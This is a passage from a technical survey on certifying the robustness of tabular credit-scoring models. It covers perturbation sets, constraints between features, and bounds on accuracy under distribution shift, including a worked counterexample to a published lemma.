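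Distance is also a poor measure of change for categorical features. Models usually receive these in one-hot form, with one column per category, set to 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. Changing "rents" to "owns" alters two columns by 1, so without further scaling its size is 1 in $\ell_\infty$, 1.41 in $\ell_2$ and 2 in $\ell_1$. Every other swap has the same size, however different the categories are. An $\ell_\infty$ radius below 1 excludes all swaps, but it can include rows with fractional values, such as 0.9 for "rents" and 0.1 for "owns". Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, call such rows invalid, along with rows in which a categorical feature has several active values or none.

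### Allowances in the column's own units

The simplest fix is to give each feature its own radius, such as $4,000 for income and 1 for the number of missed payments. The perturbation set is then a box. Dividing each column by its radius turns the box into an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1, so any $\ell_\infty$ verifier can certify robustness over it. The box can also be asymmetric. If applicants overstate their income but rarely understate it, the income range can run from $4,000 below the stated figure up to the figure itself.

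A feature with an allowance of zero is immutable. Immutable features make certification easier because the verifier has fewer values to vary. Whether a feature should be immutable depends on what could change it. An applicant cannot alter a field that the lender fills in, but the lender's staff can still enter it incorrectly.

A misplaced decimal point requires a different perturbation set, because one field may be wrong by any amount while the others are right. An $\ell_0$ limit, which restricts how many fields can change, describes this case, and verifiers can quickly certify robustness under it for single trees and ensembles of stumps.

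A row has a finite number of possible category swaps, so a verifier can try them all. With seven categorical features of five values each, there are 365 ways to change at most two of them (including no change), and the verifier can compute a numerical certificate for each. Allowing up to four changes raises the count to 11,565, which is feasible for a fast verifier but not for one that needs minutes per case.

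### Numbers and categories together

A row can have errors in its categorical and numeric columns at the same time, and a separate certificate for each kind of column does not cover this case. Suppose an applicant scores 60 and the cut-off is 50. A wrong category can lower the score by at most 6 points, and so can errors in the numbers. Neither alone changes the decision, but together they can lower the score to 48.

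Horváth and colleagues solve the problem for their smoothed ensembles of stumps. They add random noise only to the numerical features. For the categorical features, their method finds the largest total loss, as in the $\ell_0$ check for stumps, and subtracts it from every possible score before computing the probability of approval under noise.

Suppose the ensemble approves scores above 0.50, and one wrong category can lower the score by at most 0.05 and two by at most 0.08. Certifying an approval then requires a noisy-score threshold of 0.55 if one category may be wrong and 0.58 if two may be. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the noisy score exceeds 0.50, 0.55 and 0.58 with probabilities of 0.95, 0.84 and 0.69. The certified $\ell_2$ radius is then 0.41 with no wrong category, 0.25 with one and 0.12 with two. The categorical part is exact because each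 category's effect on the score is independent of the others.

Most of the balanced certified accuracies given earlier for the Adult and credit data were calculated with the categories held fixed. The table adds results with some categories wrong. The Adult data has eight categorical features and the credit data has seven.

| Model and wrong categories | Adult, $\ell_2$ radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Credit, $\ell_2$ radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
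|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, none wrong | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| All features, one wrong | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| All features, two wrong | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Numerical features only | 74.9% | 42.4% | 14.5% | 56.1% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

At a radius of 1.0, a model with all the features has a higher certified accuracy than one with only the numbers, even if two of its categories are wrong. Horváth and colleagues conclude that categorical features make a model much more robust to numerical changes, which is true but follows partly from the choice of perturbation set. Their credit model trained on categorical features alone has a certified accuracy of 70.7% when no category is wrong. Because it ignores the numbers, it keeps that accuracy at every $\ell_2$ radius and beats the full model at a radius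 of 1.0. With one wrong category, its certified accuracy drops to 48.2%. A lender that compared the models only under $\ell_2$ changes would favour whichever relied most on the categorical columns, which those changes don't affect.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), Delattre, Wu and colleagues extend joint certificates to any classifier. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the numbers and randomly swaps categories, then finds the worst case over all changes that alter at most $d$ categories and move the numbers by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most $\epsilon$. They prove that two separate smoothing certificates do not in general combine into a joint one, for much the same reason as in the example with the score of 60.

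Random swaps alone are awkward to handle because the calculation compares how likely each noisy input is before and after the change, and with categories this ratio jumps between a few values. Adding Gaussian noise makes the ratio vary continuously, so the worst case depends on a single threshold that a computer can find by a one-dimensional search. This more general method requires sampling, which Horváth and colleagues avoid. Delattre and colleagues developed the method mainly for filters that judge a text and an image together, but they also apply it to a table with mixed features.

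### Ties between columns

If a table contains a loan's amount, interest rate, term and monthly instalment, any three of these columns determine the fourth. For example, a $10,000 loan at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of $332 over 36 months, or $222 over 60 months. A box around a row lets each column vary independently, so it includes impossible rows, such as one with a larger loan, a shorter term, the same rate and a smaller instalment.

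Simonetto and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a general way to describe which rows are possible. It uses four types of constraint:

- which features an attacker can change
- the lowest and highest value of each feature
- whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category
- how features relate to each other.

The paper provides a small formal language for relations between features, with arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". In its credit example, the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. The language can also refer to a feature's original value, so a rule can allow a number to rise but not fall.

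An attack program measures how badly a row breaks the rules by turning each relation into a penalty that is zero when the relation holds. For $a \le b$ the penalty is $\max(0, a-b)$, and for $a=b$ it is $|a-b|$. A row with 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2. The attack then searches for a row that changes the decision and has a penalty of zero.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built a benchmark called TabularBench on this scheme. After an extensive review, they found only five public datasets that came from real applications and had both a yes-or-no outcome and known relations between features.

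| Dataset | Task | Features | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (LendingClub loans) | credit scoring | 28 | 9 |
| URL | phishing detection | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 |
| CTU | detection of botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |
| Malware | detection of malicious software | 24,222 | 7 |

The paper's appendix gives different counts for the loan data, with 47 input columns after one-hot encoding and 10 relations, 7 of them non-linear. Altered rows cannot change the 19 columns that LendingClub controls. Altered values must also stay within the range in the training data, so an altered row cannot have, for example, a debt ratio above the highest in that data, though a borrower from a new population can.

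On top of these constraints, TabularBench limits the $\ell_2$ size of the change, normally to 0.5. Simonetto and colleagues chose $\ell_2$ because it is well established. They note that nobody has compared the rival measures of how noticeable a change is with human judgement or with each other.

The benchmark counts an altered row that breaks a constraint as a failed attack, as if a monitoring system had stopped it. An attack that ignores the constraints produces many such rows, which makes the model look more robust than it is. For models with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to attacks that respect the constraints.

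The attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) infers the constraints from the data, and the paper reports accuracy only on the altered rows that satisfy them. This can give a quite different figure from counting invalid rows as failed attacks. Suppose an attack alters 100 correctly classified rows, 50 of the altered rows break a constraint, and 20 of the other 50 change the decision. Robust accuracy is 80% if the invalid rows count as failed attacks and 60% if the tester drops them.

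A certificate can safely ignore the constraints if the box contains every possible row, because a proof for the whole box covers those rows too. If an error in the term could turn 36 months into 60, for example, the box must allow the instalment to change by at least $110. The only drawback of ignoring the constraints is that some stable decisions go uncertified.

A verifier could also use the constraints to certify more rows. The MILP and SMT methods for tree ensembles already describe the problem as a list of conditions, so they could include a linear relation, such as the one between open and total accounts, as another condition. The formula for an instalment is non-linear and would be harder to include. In both papers, Simonetto and colleagues only attack their models, so their results show that constraints affect measured robustness but not how many more rows a constraint-aware verifier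 could certify.

### What a change costs

Someone who wants to cheat a model cares less about the distance between two rows than about the effort of changing one into the other. A loan applicant can lower their card utilisation by paying off the card a few days before the lender checks it, but actually raising their income takes longer.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, measured changes by their cost to a card fraudster. After interviews with fraud experts, they set prices on a scale from 0 to 100:

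| Change to a transaction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

The penalty for a shift in time grows with the logarithm of the shift, so even a one-hour delay has a penalty of about 13. Melo and colleagues describe the penalties as illustrative.

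They change the raw fields and then update the features computed from them. If a card has spent $1,200 in the last hour and the fraudster cuts the current transaction from $100 to $50, the hourly total must fall to $1,150. A change in the time of the transaction is harder to account for, because it alters which other transactions fall within the hour. In these cases, they estimate the new totals with lookup tables and a regression model.

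The costs of separate changes add up, as distances do in the $\ell_1$ norm, so the knapsack methods for stumps could in principle certify a model against every fraud below a given cost. However, the totals are estimates, and a proof would need exact values or guaranteed bounds. Melo and colleagues used the costs only for attacks and adversarial training.

### Measures of a noticeable change

He and colleagues score successful attacks by how inconspicuous the altered row is, and use four measures. Proximity is the $\ell_p$ distance from the original row, and sparsity is the number of changed features. The other two bring in the spread of the data. For a change $\delta$, they are

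$$\text{deviation}=\sqrt{\delta\,V^{-1}\delta^{\top}},\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\text{SD}_i},$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $\text{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$. Sensitivity is an $\ell_1$ norm in units of standard deviations. With the figures from the scaling example, $4,000 of income counts as 0.1 and one missed payment as 1.25.

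Deviation, also known as the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for correlations between columns. Suppose loan amount and income have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a deviation of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 4.47, although the two changes have the same $\ell_2$ size. The benchmark marks a row as an outlier when its deviation exceeds a statistical threshold. With two features, the threshold at the 5% level is 2.45, so only the second change would exceed it.

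Verifiers could use most of these measures to limit how much a row may change, although He et al. apply them only after an attack has finished. Proximity and sensitivity are ordinary norms apart from the scaling, and sparsity is $\ell_0$. A limit on deviation gives a tilted ellipsoid, which randomized smoothing can certify if the noise has the same correlations as the data. Horváth et al.'s exact method would not work for this ellipsoid, because it needs independent noise for each feature.

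Silva and colleagues combine a distance with a plausibility limit in their testing tool, AURORA. The distance is Euclidean for scaled numerical features and counts changed one-hot columns for categories. Attacks count fully up to a threshold $T$, and less beyond it, down to a tenth at a distance of $2T$. The threshold is

$$T = 2C+\sum_j|\text{median}(X_j)|,$$

with $C$ categorical features and numerical columns $X_j$. Since each swap alters two one-hot columns, an attack can change every category in the row without exceeding $T$. An applicant with a different job, home, marital status and loan purpose is hardly the same applicant with a small error. The medians also depend on the scaling, so the formula does not escape the problem of units.

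Making changes inconspicuous may not be the right aim in lending. He and colleagues take the idea from images, where a person compares two pictures. A loan officer normally sees only one version of the application, so an income that is $30,000 too high may attract no attention if it fits the applicant's job.

### Errors, manipulation and missing fields

The right perturbation set depends on what goes wrong with the row. Measurement error can affect any field, including those the lender fills in, but it usually stays within limits that an audit could estimate, so a box with an allowance for each feature suits it. Manipulation affects only the fields an applicant controls, tends to change them in the applicant's favor, and is limited by the money or effort it takes. A missing field has no value until the lender's system fills one in, and a stale field may be off by any amount, so for these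 a limit on the number of affected fields makes more sense than a limit on the distance.

*Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) studies missing and unreliable fields. It groups all columns derived from the same raw field and simulates losing that field by replacing the group with a neutral baseline computed from the training data. For each prediction, the method measures how much losing each field reduces the model's margin, ranks the fields by that reduction, and removes them in that order until the decision changes. The number removed is the "flip budget". The method also records how quickly the margin shrinks as fields are removed and how far a field can drift towards the baseline before the decision changes. A formula with fixed weights combines the flip budget and these two measurements into a fragility score.

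Cenacchi and colleagues tested the score on seven datasets, including the credit datasets Credit-G, Default and HELOC. They called a prediction brittle if the model gave it a probability of at least 90% but random masking, dropout or noise changed it or reduced its margin by at least half. They did not use these disturbances to calculate the score. The score had an AUROC of 0.915, meaning that a randomly chosen brittle case had a 91.5% chance of scoring higher than a non-brittle one. The best score without a fragility calculation had an AUROC of 0.510, hardly better than guessing. Reviewers who checked the 20% of cases with the highest fragility scores would find 88.9% of the brittle ones, compared with 32% to 37% using scores based on the model's confidence.

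When the researchers defined brittleness using fields that were actually missing or unavailable in the data, the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.83, compared with 0.70 or less for the best alternative. Some of this advantage is expected, because the score and the definition of brittleness are both based on weakening fields. The definition also does not depend on repayment, so the AUROC of 0.915 measures how well the score finds unstable predictions rather than wrong ones.

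In the comparison of models, better predictive performance did not always come with greater stability. On Credit-G, a random forest ranked applicants best, with an AUROC of 0.811 for the outcome, but lost an average of 48% of its margin along the removal path. A simple neural network had a lower AUROC, 0.735, but lost only 27% of its margin on average.

Despite the name, these are not local robustness certificates. Cenacchi and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee of robustness, and that its results depend on the chosen groups, baseline and order of removal. The method chooses that order greedily, so a smaller set of fields that changes the decision may exist. For a few missing fields, a lender could get a proof by testing every combination. A table with 20 fields has 210 combinations of one or two missing fields, and running the model on all of them shows whether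 any changes the decision, as long as the system always fills in the same values. Cenacchi and colleagues run a similar exhaustive search on small tables to check their greedy method.

Measurement error, manipulation and missing fields change the row but not the borrower, which is why Simonetto and colleagues can assume that an altered row keeps its true label. The assumption fails when the borrower's finances really change. An applicant who pays off $4,000 of debt may have the same new row as one whose debt was mistyped by $4,000, but the first is now a safer borrower, and a good model's prediction should reflect that.

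A change in population is different from errors in recording the same population. An allowance of $4,000 per applicant may describe the mistakes on LendingClub's 2013 forms very well, but it does not estimate how the 2016 applicants would differ or how many of them would default.

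## What can be proved about accuracy on a new population?

Accuracy on a new population depends on its inputs and outcomes, so any proof must assume something about how these relate to the old population's. This assumption is convenient to state by pairing every new case with an old one. Let $(x,y)$ be a case from the old population $P$ and $(x',y')$ its partner in the new population $Q$. The partners need not be the same person, and we can choose whichever pairing gives the strongest guarantee.

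### Cases that move and keep their outcomes

Mangal and colleagues prove a guarantee for the most favourable case, in which every row moves by at most $r$ and keeps its outcome. If the model is right about the original row $x$ and its decision there is certified at radius $r$, then $F(x')=F(x)=y=y'$, so the model is also right about the moved row $x'$. Accuracy on the new population is therefore at least the certified accuracy, $\text{CA}(r)$.

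Since a recession can break a limit on every single row, a weaker assumption limits only the average movement, to $\rho$. Some rows may then move further than $r$, but not many. If a share $s$ of them did, those rows alone would bring the average above $s\,r$, so $s$ can be at most $\rho/r$. In the worst case, the model would have been right about all of these cases and is now wrong about them. This gives

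$$\text{Acc}(F,Q)\;\ge\;\text{CA}(r)-\frac{\rho}{r}.$$

For a model with a certified accuracy of 0.80 at a radius of 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.70 if rows move by 0.01 on average and 0.30 if they move by 0.05. If they move by 0.08 or more, the guaranteed accuracy is zero. If incomes range from $0 to $200,000 and only income moves, 0.08 is an average change of $16,000.

The formula gives the tightest bound possible from a single radius. Suppose the model is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, and each of those 800 decisions flips just beyond a distance of 0.1. An average movement of 0.05 is a total of 50, which is enough to push 500 of the 800 across the boundary if everyone else stays in place. The model is then right about 300 applicants, as the formula predicts. Kumar and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on images. Their attacker looked for a change that would fool the model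 on each image and made it only if it was smaller than a threshold, so that none of the average movement was used on images that were hard to flip. There is no reason to expect a recession to single out the decisions that flip most easily, so actual losses may be much smaller than the bound allows.

Knowing the radius of every decision improves the guarantee a little. If 400 of the 800 correct decisions flip at 0.1 and the other 400 at 0.3, the worst shift with a total of 50 flips all of the first 400, which takes 40, and 33 of the others with the remaining 10. The guaranteed accuracy is then about 0.37 instead of 0.30.

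Kumar and colleagues (in the same paper) build the assumption about outcomes into their measure of distance, which is infinite between two cases with different labels. The distance between two populations is then the smallest average distance between paired cases, over all pairings in which every label matches. But if the default rate changes, as LendingClub's did between 2013 and 2016, no such pairing exists, so the distance is infinite and this type of certificate gives no guarantee.

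One can relax the assumption by letting a share $\kappa$ of the pairs have different outcomes, which lowers the bound to

$$\text{Acc}(F,Q)\;\ge\;\text{CA}(r)-\frac{\rho}{r}-\kappa.$$

For LendingClub, $\kappa$ is at least 0.077, the rise in its default rate. For the model that approves everyone, $r$ can be large enough to make $\rho/r$ negligible, and the bound then equals the model's accuracy on the 2016 loans, 76.7%. But the lender can calculate this bound only once it knows the new default rate.

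Kumar and colleagues call the shifts they cover covariate shifts, but the term usually means that $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Inflation that raises every income by 10% fits their definition because it changes the recorded incomes but not the outcomes. It also changes $P(y\mid x)$, since an applicant with a recorded income of $44,000 is now as risky as one with $40,000 used to be. A covariate shift in the usual sense tends to change the default rate, which makes their distance infinite. Their assumption therefore suits recording errors and general inflation better than a change in who applies.

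It also makes $\rho$ hard to estimate. Comparing old and new rows without their outcomes can underestimate it. Suppose half of all applicants have a card utilisation of 20% and repay, and the other half have 80% and default. If the two groups then swap outcomes, the mix of rows stays the same, but a pairing that matches outcomes has to move everyone by 60 points. The accuracy of a model with its cut-off at 50% falls from 100% to 0%. For recording errors, a lender can measure the movement by auditing a sample of forms, which gives it the stated and the true figures for the same people.

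### A stable model that fails and a fragile one that does not

A certificate does not protect accuracy on a new population when rows do not keep their outcomes as their inputs shift. In the following example, a lender has two types of applicant, and each type's chance of default never changes.

| Type of applicant | Chance of default | Share of old population | Share of new population |
|---|---|---|---|
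| Lower card utilisation | 5% | 90% | 30% |
| Higher card utilisation | 55% | 10% | 70% |
| All applicants | | 10% default | 40% default |

This is a pure covariate shift. The model that approves everyone has 90% certified accuracy at every radius on the old population, but 60% accuracy on the new one. The example works however close together the rows are, even if the two types differ by only a few points of utilisation.

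A model can also have a certified accuracy of 0 and still predict perfectly after a shift. Suppose that applicants with a debt-to-income ratio of up to 40% repay, that all others default, and that the model has learned exactly this rule. If half of the applicants have a ratio of 39.9% and the other half 40.1%, a change of slightly more than 0.1 percentage points flips any decision, so the certified accuracy at a radius of one point is 0. The model is nevertheless right about every applicant, and it remains so under any covariate shift, because such a shift changes who applies but not the rule that determines who repays.

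A similar result holds when outcomes are uncertain, as real ones are. A model that approves exactly those applicants whose chance of default is below 50% is the most accurate possible for every mix of applicants, however small the radii of its decisions are. A covariate shift can lower its accuracy, but no other model will do better on the new population.

Ranking these models by their certificates would put them in the wrong order.

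### Certificates from noisy inputs

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for a model that adds random noise to each row once and then classifies the noisy copy. The bound doesn't use the radii of individual decisions.

1. As in randomized smoothing, the noisy copies of two nearby rows mostly overlap, so the chance of a correct answer can differ between the rows by no more than the part that doesn't overlap.
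2. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and an $\ell_2$ distance of $t$, this part is $\text{erf}\big(t/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where erf is the error function from statistics.
3. The curve flattens as $t$ grows, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance.

Accuracy on the new population is therefore at least

$$\text{(noisy accuracy on } P) - \text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

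For small $\rho$ the loss is about $0.4\,\rho/\sigma$. The table compares this with the bound from certified radii.

| Average movement $\rho$ | Bound from certified accuracy of 0.80 at $r=0.1$ | Bound from noisy accuracy of 0.80 with $\sigma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.67 |

The noisy bound falls much more slowly, but it may start lower. If every feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and incomes span $200,000, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 would change a stated income of $60,000 by $50,000 or more about a third of the time. A credit model given such noisy rows is unlikely to be as accurate as it was without noise.

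The method makes no assumption about the model, so it also works for tree ensembles. The lender only has to estimate the noisy accuracy on old cases with known outcomes. In the paper's experiments, this took 100,000 samples and about 25 seconds, and the estimate held with 99.9% confidence. The distance $\rho$ is still an assumption, so the lender gets a curve of guaranteed accuracy against $\rho$ and must decide which point on it applies.

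All the tests used images. For natural shifts, Kumar and colleagues changed the colour balance, hue, brightness or saturation of small photographs, and measured distance by the size of the adjustment rather than the change in pixel values. One version of the classifier used a randomly chosen colour channel and had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Similarly, a lending model that uses only the ratio of debt to income makes the same decisions after inflation multiplies incomes and debts by the same factor.

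Strong guarantees of this kind are possible because the researchers know the formula for how the data changes, which nobody has for a recession. The paper warns that fixed distances may not suit more complicated changes, and leaves shifts in areas such as user preferences to future research.

### Bounds that treat the model as a black box

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, drop the assumption that cases keep their outcomes. They measure how much the old and new populations overlap, instead of how far cases move. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of each combination of row and outcome, the Hellinger distance $H$ satisfies

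$$1-H^2=\sum \sqrt{p\,q}.$$

It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. The largest possible error rate on any population within distance $H$ of the old one is

$$\sin^2(\alpha+\beta),\qquad\text{where } \sin^2\alpha=\text{old error rate and } \cos\beta=1-H^2.$$

(The paper gives a longer but equivalent expression.) The bound guarantees nothing once $\alpha+\beta$ reaches 90 degrees. The worst population gives more weight to the cases the model gets wrong and less to those it gets right.

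The bound can be exact. If defaults rise from 10% to 40% as a pure label shift, $H$ is 0.255. For the model that approves everyone, which starts with an error rate of 10%, the formula then gives a maximum error rate of 40%, and the actual rate is also 40%. The two match because this model's errors are exactly the defaults, which makes the label shift the worst case.

The covariate shift in the example with two types of applicant also raises defaults from 10% to 40%, but there $H$ is 0.465 and the bound on the error rate is 70%, while the true error rate is still 40%. Weber and colleagues call this gap intrinsic. The bound covers every population at the given distance, including many that no covariate shift could produce.

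The bound loosens quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on data with 20 independent, normally distributed features. Under covariate shift, the bound on its error rate is 27% if each feature's mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, and 94% if each shifts by 0.5. A sales channel column alone can make the bound uninformative if all new applicants come through a channel that no old applicant used.

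The lender must estimate the old error rate, which is easy, and the Hellinger distance, which usually isn't. Under label shift, the distance depends only on the old and new default rates. Under covariate shift, the lender could in principle estimate it from rows without outcomes, but Weber and colleagues call this largely an open problem. If the chance of default for a given row may have changed too, the lender needs new outcomes to estimate the distance.

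The experiments support the bound's validity. The researchers drew 100,000 random label distributions for photographs and for Yelp reviews, and the measured losses stayed within the computed limits by a clear margin. In a synthetic comparison, two earlier bounds that used the Wasserstein distance became looser as the network grew, while the new one hardly changed.

The bound hardly changed because it uses almost nothing about the model. Two models with the same error rate on the old population have the same guarantee, even if one has certificates for all its decisions and the other has none. A larger certified radius therefore does not improve the guarantee for a bank that relies on this bound.

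### A separate term for concept shift

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give a bound in which both distance and outcomes appear. They pair old and new rows so that partners are close together on average, with a small penalty term that makes the best pairing unique. The covariate term $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the average distance between partners plus the penalty. The concept term $S_{\text{con}}$ is the average difference between the partners' outcome distributions, which for loans is the difference between their chances of default. The bound is

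$$\text{error}_Q\;\le\;\text{error}_P+L_h L'_\ell\,S_{\text{cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\text{con}}.$$

Here $L_h$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, and $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ are upper bounds on how fast the loss changes with the prediction and the outcome, respectively. If the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted chance of default and the outcome (1 for a default and 0 for repayment), $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ are both 1.

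The model that approves everyone in effect predicts a zero chance of default, so $L_h=0$ and the covariate term vanishes. In the example with two types, the best pairing keeps as many people as possible within their own type and matches the remaining 60% of the old population, all with lower utilisation, to new applicants with higher utilisation. Their chances of default differ by 50 points, so the concept term is $0.6\times0.5=0.3$. The bound is $0.1+0+0.3=0.4$, which equals the new error. The concept term compares the outcomes of neighbouring rows rather than identical ones, so it is large here even though this is a pure covariate shift, and it remains well defined when old and new rows don't overlap.

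The bound requires the model to have a Lipschitz constant, which tree ensembles lack. It also requires a loss that changes gradually, but a prediction switches abruptly between right and wrong at the cut-off. For most models, the bound therefore covers errors in predicted probabilities but not wrong decisions.

Estimating the concept term requires outcomes from the new population, and a lender that has those can measure the new accuracy directly. The bound can then help explain a drop in accuracy by showing how much each term could have contributed, but the lender still has to wait for the outcomes.

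Both terms are difficult to estimate from samples. The distance between two samples overestimates the distance between their populations, even when both samples come from the same population. In $d$ dimensions, this error shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ with the sample size $N$, so with 20 features, halving the error takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for the error by splitting each sample in half and measuring the distance between the halves, which should be zero because they come from the same population. They then square the distances and subtract. The corrected estimate is much more accurate, but it can fall below the true distance, and then the result is no longer a guarantee.

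The estimate of the concept term is biased upwards when outcomes are partly random, because it compares actual outcomes, whereas the definition compares chances. Two applicants who each have a 5% chance of default will have different outcomes 9.5% of the time. In the example with two types, the estimate would be about 0.41 instead of 0.30, so the estimated bound on the error would be about 51%. Even with no shift, the estimate from two samples of the old population would be 0.135 instead of 0. The paper argues that this bias is small when the features predict the outcome well, but loan defaults are rarely that predictable.

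In a test on tabular data, Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose stability, then tested it on 120 other families. The estimated bounds tended to be just above the measured errors, and the concept term was the main reason for the failures. On a set of photographs and drawings in different styles, the bound was much looser, although it rose and fell with the error.

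### A claimed guarantee under covariate shift

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, claim a bound with no concept term. They state that under covariate shift

$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+\rho\,L_\ell L_f,$$

where $R$ is the average loss, $\rho$ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between old and new rows, $L_\ell$ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and $L_f$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. If this were true, it would be very useful. A verifier would supply $L_f$, rows without outcomes would supply $\rho$, and a lender could guarantee its performance on new applicants before any of them had repaid or defaulted.

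The model that approves everyone is a counterexample to the claim. Suppose $f$ predicts a default probability of 0 for every row, and the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, capped at 1. Every assumption of the theorem holds in the example with two types. The shift is a pure covariate shift, $L_\ell=1$ and $L_f=0$. The claimed bound on the new average loss is 0.10 for any $\rho$, but the actual value is 0.40.

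The mistake is in the proof of the lemma from which the theorem follows (Lemma 3.8). The proof defines $g(x)$ as the expected loss for applicants with row $x$, and tries to show that $g$ cannot change faster than $L_\ell L_f$. It does so by writing

$$g(x)-g(x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),Y)-\ell(f(x'),Y)\,\big|\,X=x\big].$$

Both losses on the right use the outcomes of applicants with row $x$. But $g(x')$ is an average over the outcomes of applicants with row $x'$, who may be riskier. The correct difference includes another term,

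$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x'),Y)\mid X=x\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x'),Y)\mid X=x'\big],$$

which is the change in loss when the prediction stays the same and the risk differs. No property of the model limits it. Between the two types of applicant it is $0.05-0.55=-0.50$, while the proof treats it as zero.

The surrounding text doesn't correct the error. Gokavarapu and colleagues remark that $g$ is unknown because it depends on the distribution of outcomes, and they present replacing its Lipschitz constant with a computed one as their new step, but that replacement is invalid. They also give a counterexample to careless claims about small shifts. It too uses a constant model, but it changes every outcome from 0 to 1, and they attribute the failure to a violation of the covariate shift assumption. The example with two types doesn't violate that assumption. Their later bound for additive models,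 which sum one function per feature, relies on the same argument and fails in the same way when every function is zero. Their results on the soundness of verifiers do not depend on the lemma.

One of two ways to repair the bound is to assume that cases keep their outcomes as they move. A worked example in the paper in effect assumes this when it describes the labels as "carried by" the old sample. The inequality is then true, but $\rho$ has to be the distance that matches cases by outcome, which can't be determined from rows without outcomes.

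The other repair keeps covariate shift and adds a term for how quickly risk changes from one row to the next. If the chance of default changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+\rho\,(L_\ell L_f+K).$$

If the two types of applicant are a distance $t$ apart, then $\rho=0.6\,t$ and $K=0.5/t$, so the bound is $0.10+0.30=0.40$, as it should be. But no verifier can compute $K$, because it describes the borrowers, not the model. Making the model smoother reduces $L_f$ but does not change $K$. If risk rises steeply with some feature, a small shift in that feature can greatly increase the error of even a perfectly stable model.

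### Certificates for new applicants whose outcomes are unknown

Since certificates don't depend on outcomes, a lender can immediately compute $S(r)$, the share of new applicants whose decisions have a certificate at radius $r$. If errors in the new forms leave every recorded row within $r$ of the true one, each certified decision is the same as it would have been on the true row. Accuracy on the recorded rows can therefore differ from accuracy on the true rows by at most $1-S(r)$. If 92% of new applicants have certified decisions, these errors can change accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

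If $S(r)$ falls from 90% to 75%, more applicants are close to the cut-off, and errors in their forms matter more. Accuracy may have fallen too, since borderline cases are often the hardest to predict, so the fall is a reason to check it. But either can fall without the other. For the model that approves everyone, $S(r)$ stays at 100% while accuracy drops by 30 points. For the model with the exact 40% rule, replacing applicants who have ratios of 20% and 60% with applicants who have ratios of 39.9% and 40.1% would reduce $S(r)$ at a radius of one point from 100% to 0, while accuracy would stay at 100%.

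Without an assumption about outcomes, the certificates are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100% on the new population, because the same new rows could belong to people who all turn out as the model predicted or to people who all turn out the opposite way.

Under pure covariate shift the rows do contain enough information, but the lender has to use them differently. It can reweight old applicants, whose outcomes it knows, to match the new mix. In the example with two types, each old applicant with lower utilisation gets a weight of 1/3 and each one with higher utilisation a weight of 7. The reweighted accuracy of the model that approves everyone is

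$$0.9\times\tfrac13\times0.95+0.1\times7\times0.45=0.60,$$

which is the true figure. This calculation uses no certificates. It does need old applicants of every type that appears in the new population, and here a tenth of the old sample carries 70% of the weight, so the estimate would be less precise than the sample size suggests.

Reweighting fails when outcomes change for the same inputs. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, show this for another type of certificate. They study systems that answer only when a prediction looks reliable, and use labelled data to certify that at least, say, 90% of the answers are right. The guarantee covers only the population that supplied the labelled data. In one test, a system sorts requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of the total, the share of right answers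 fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

When the researchers instead changed the outcomes and left the inputs alone, comparing old and new inputs did not help correct for the shift. With a 5% shift, new labels restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, but the system had to answer only about half as many requests as before. With a 10% shift, it stopped answering entirely. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. A lender would wait even longer, because each check needs a loan that has had time to default.

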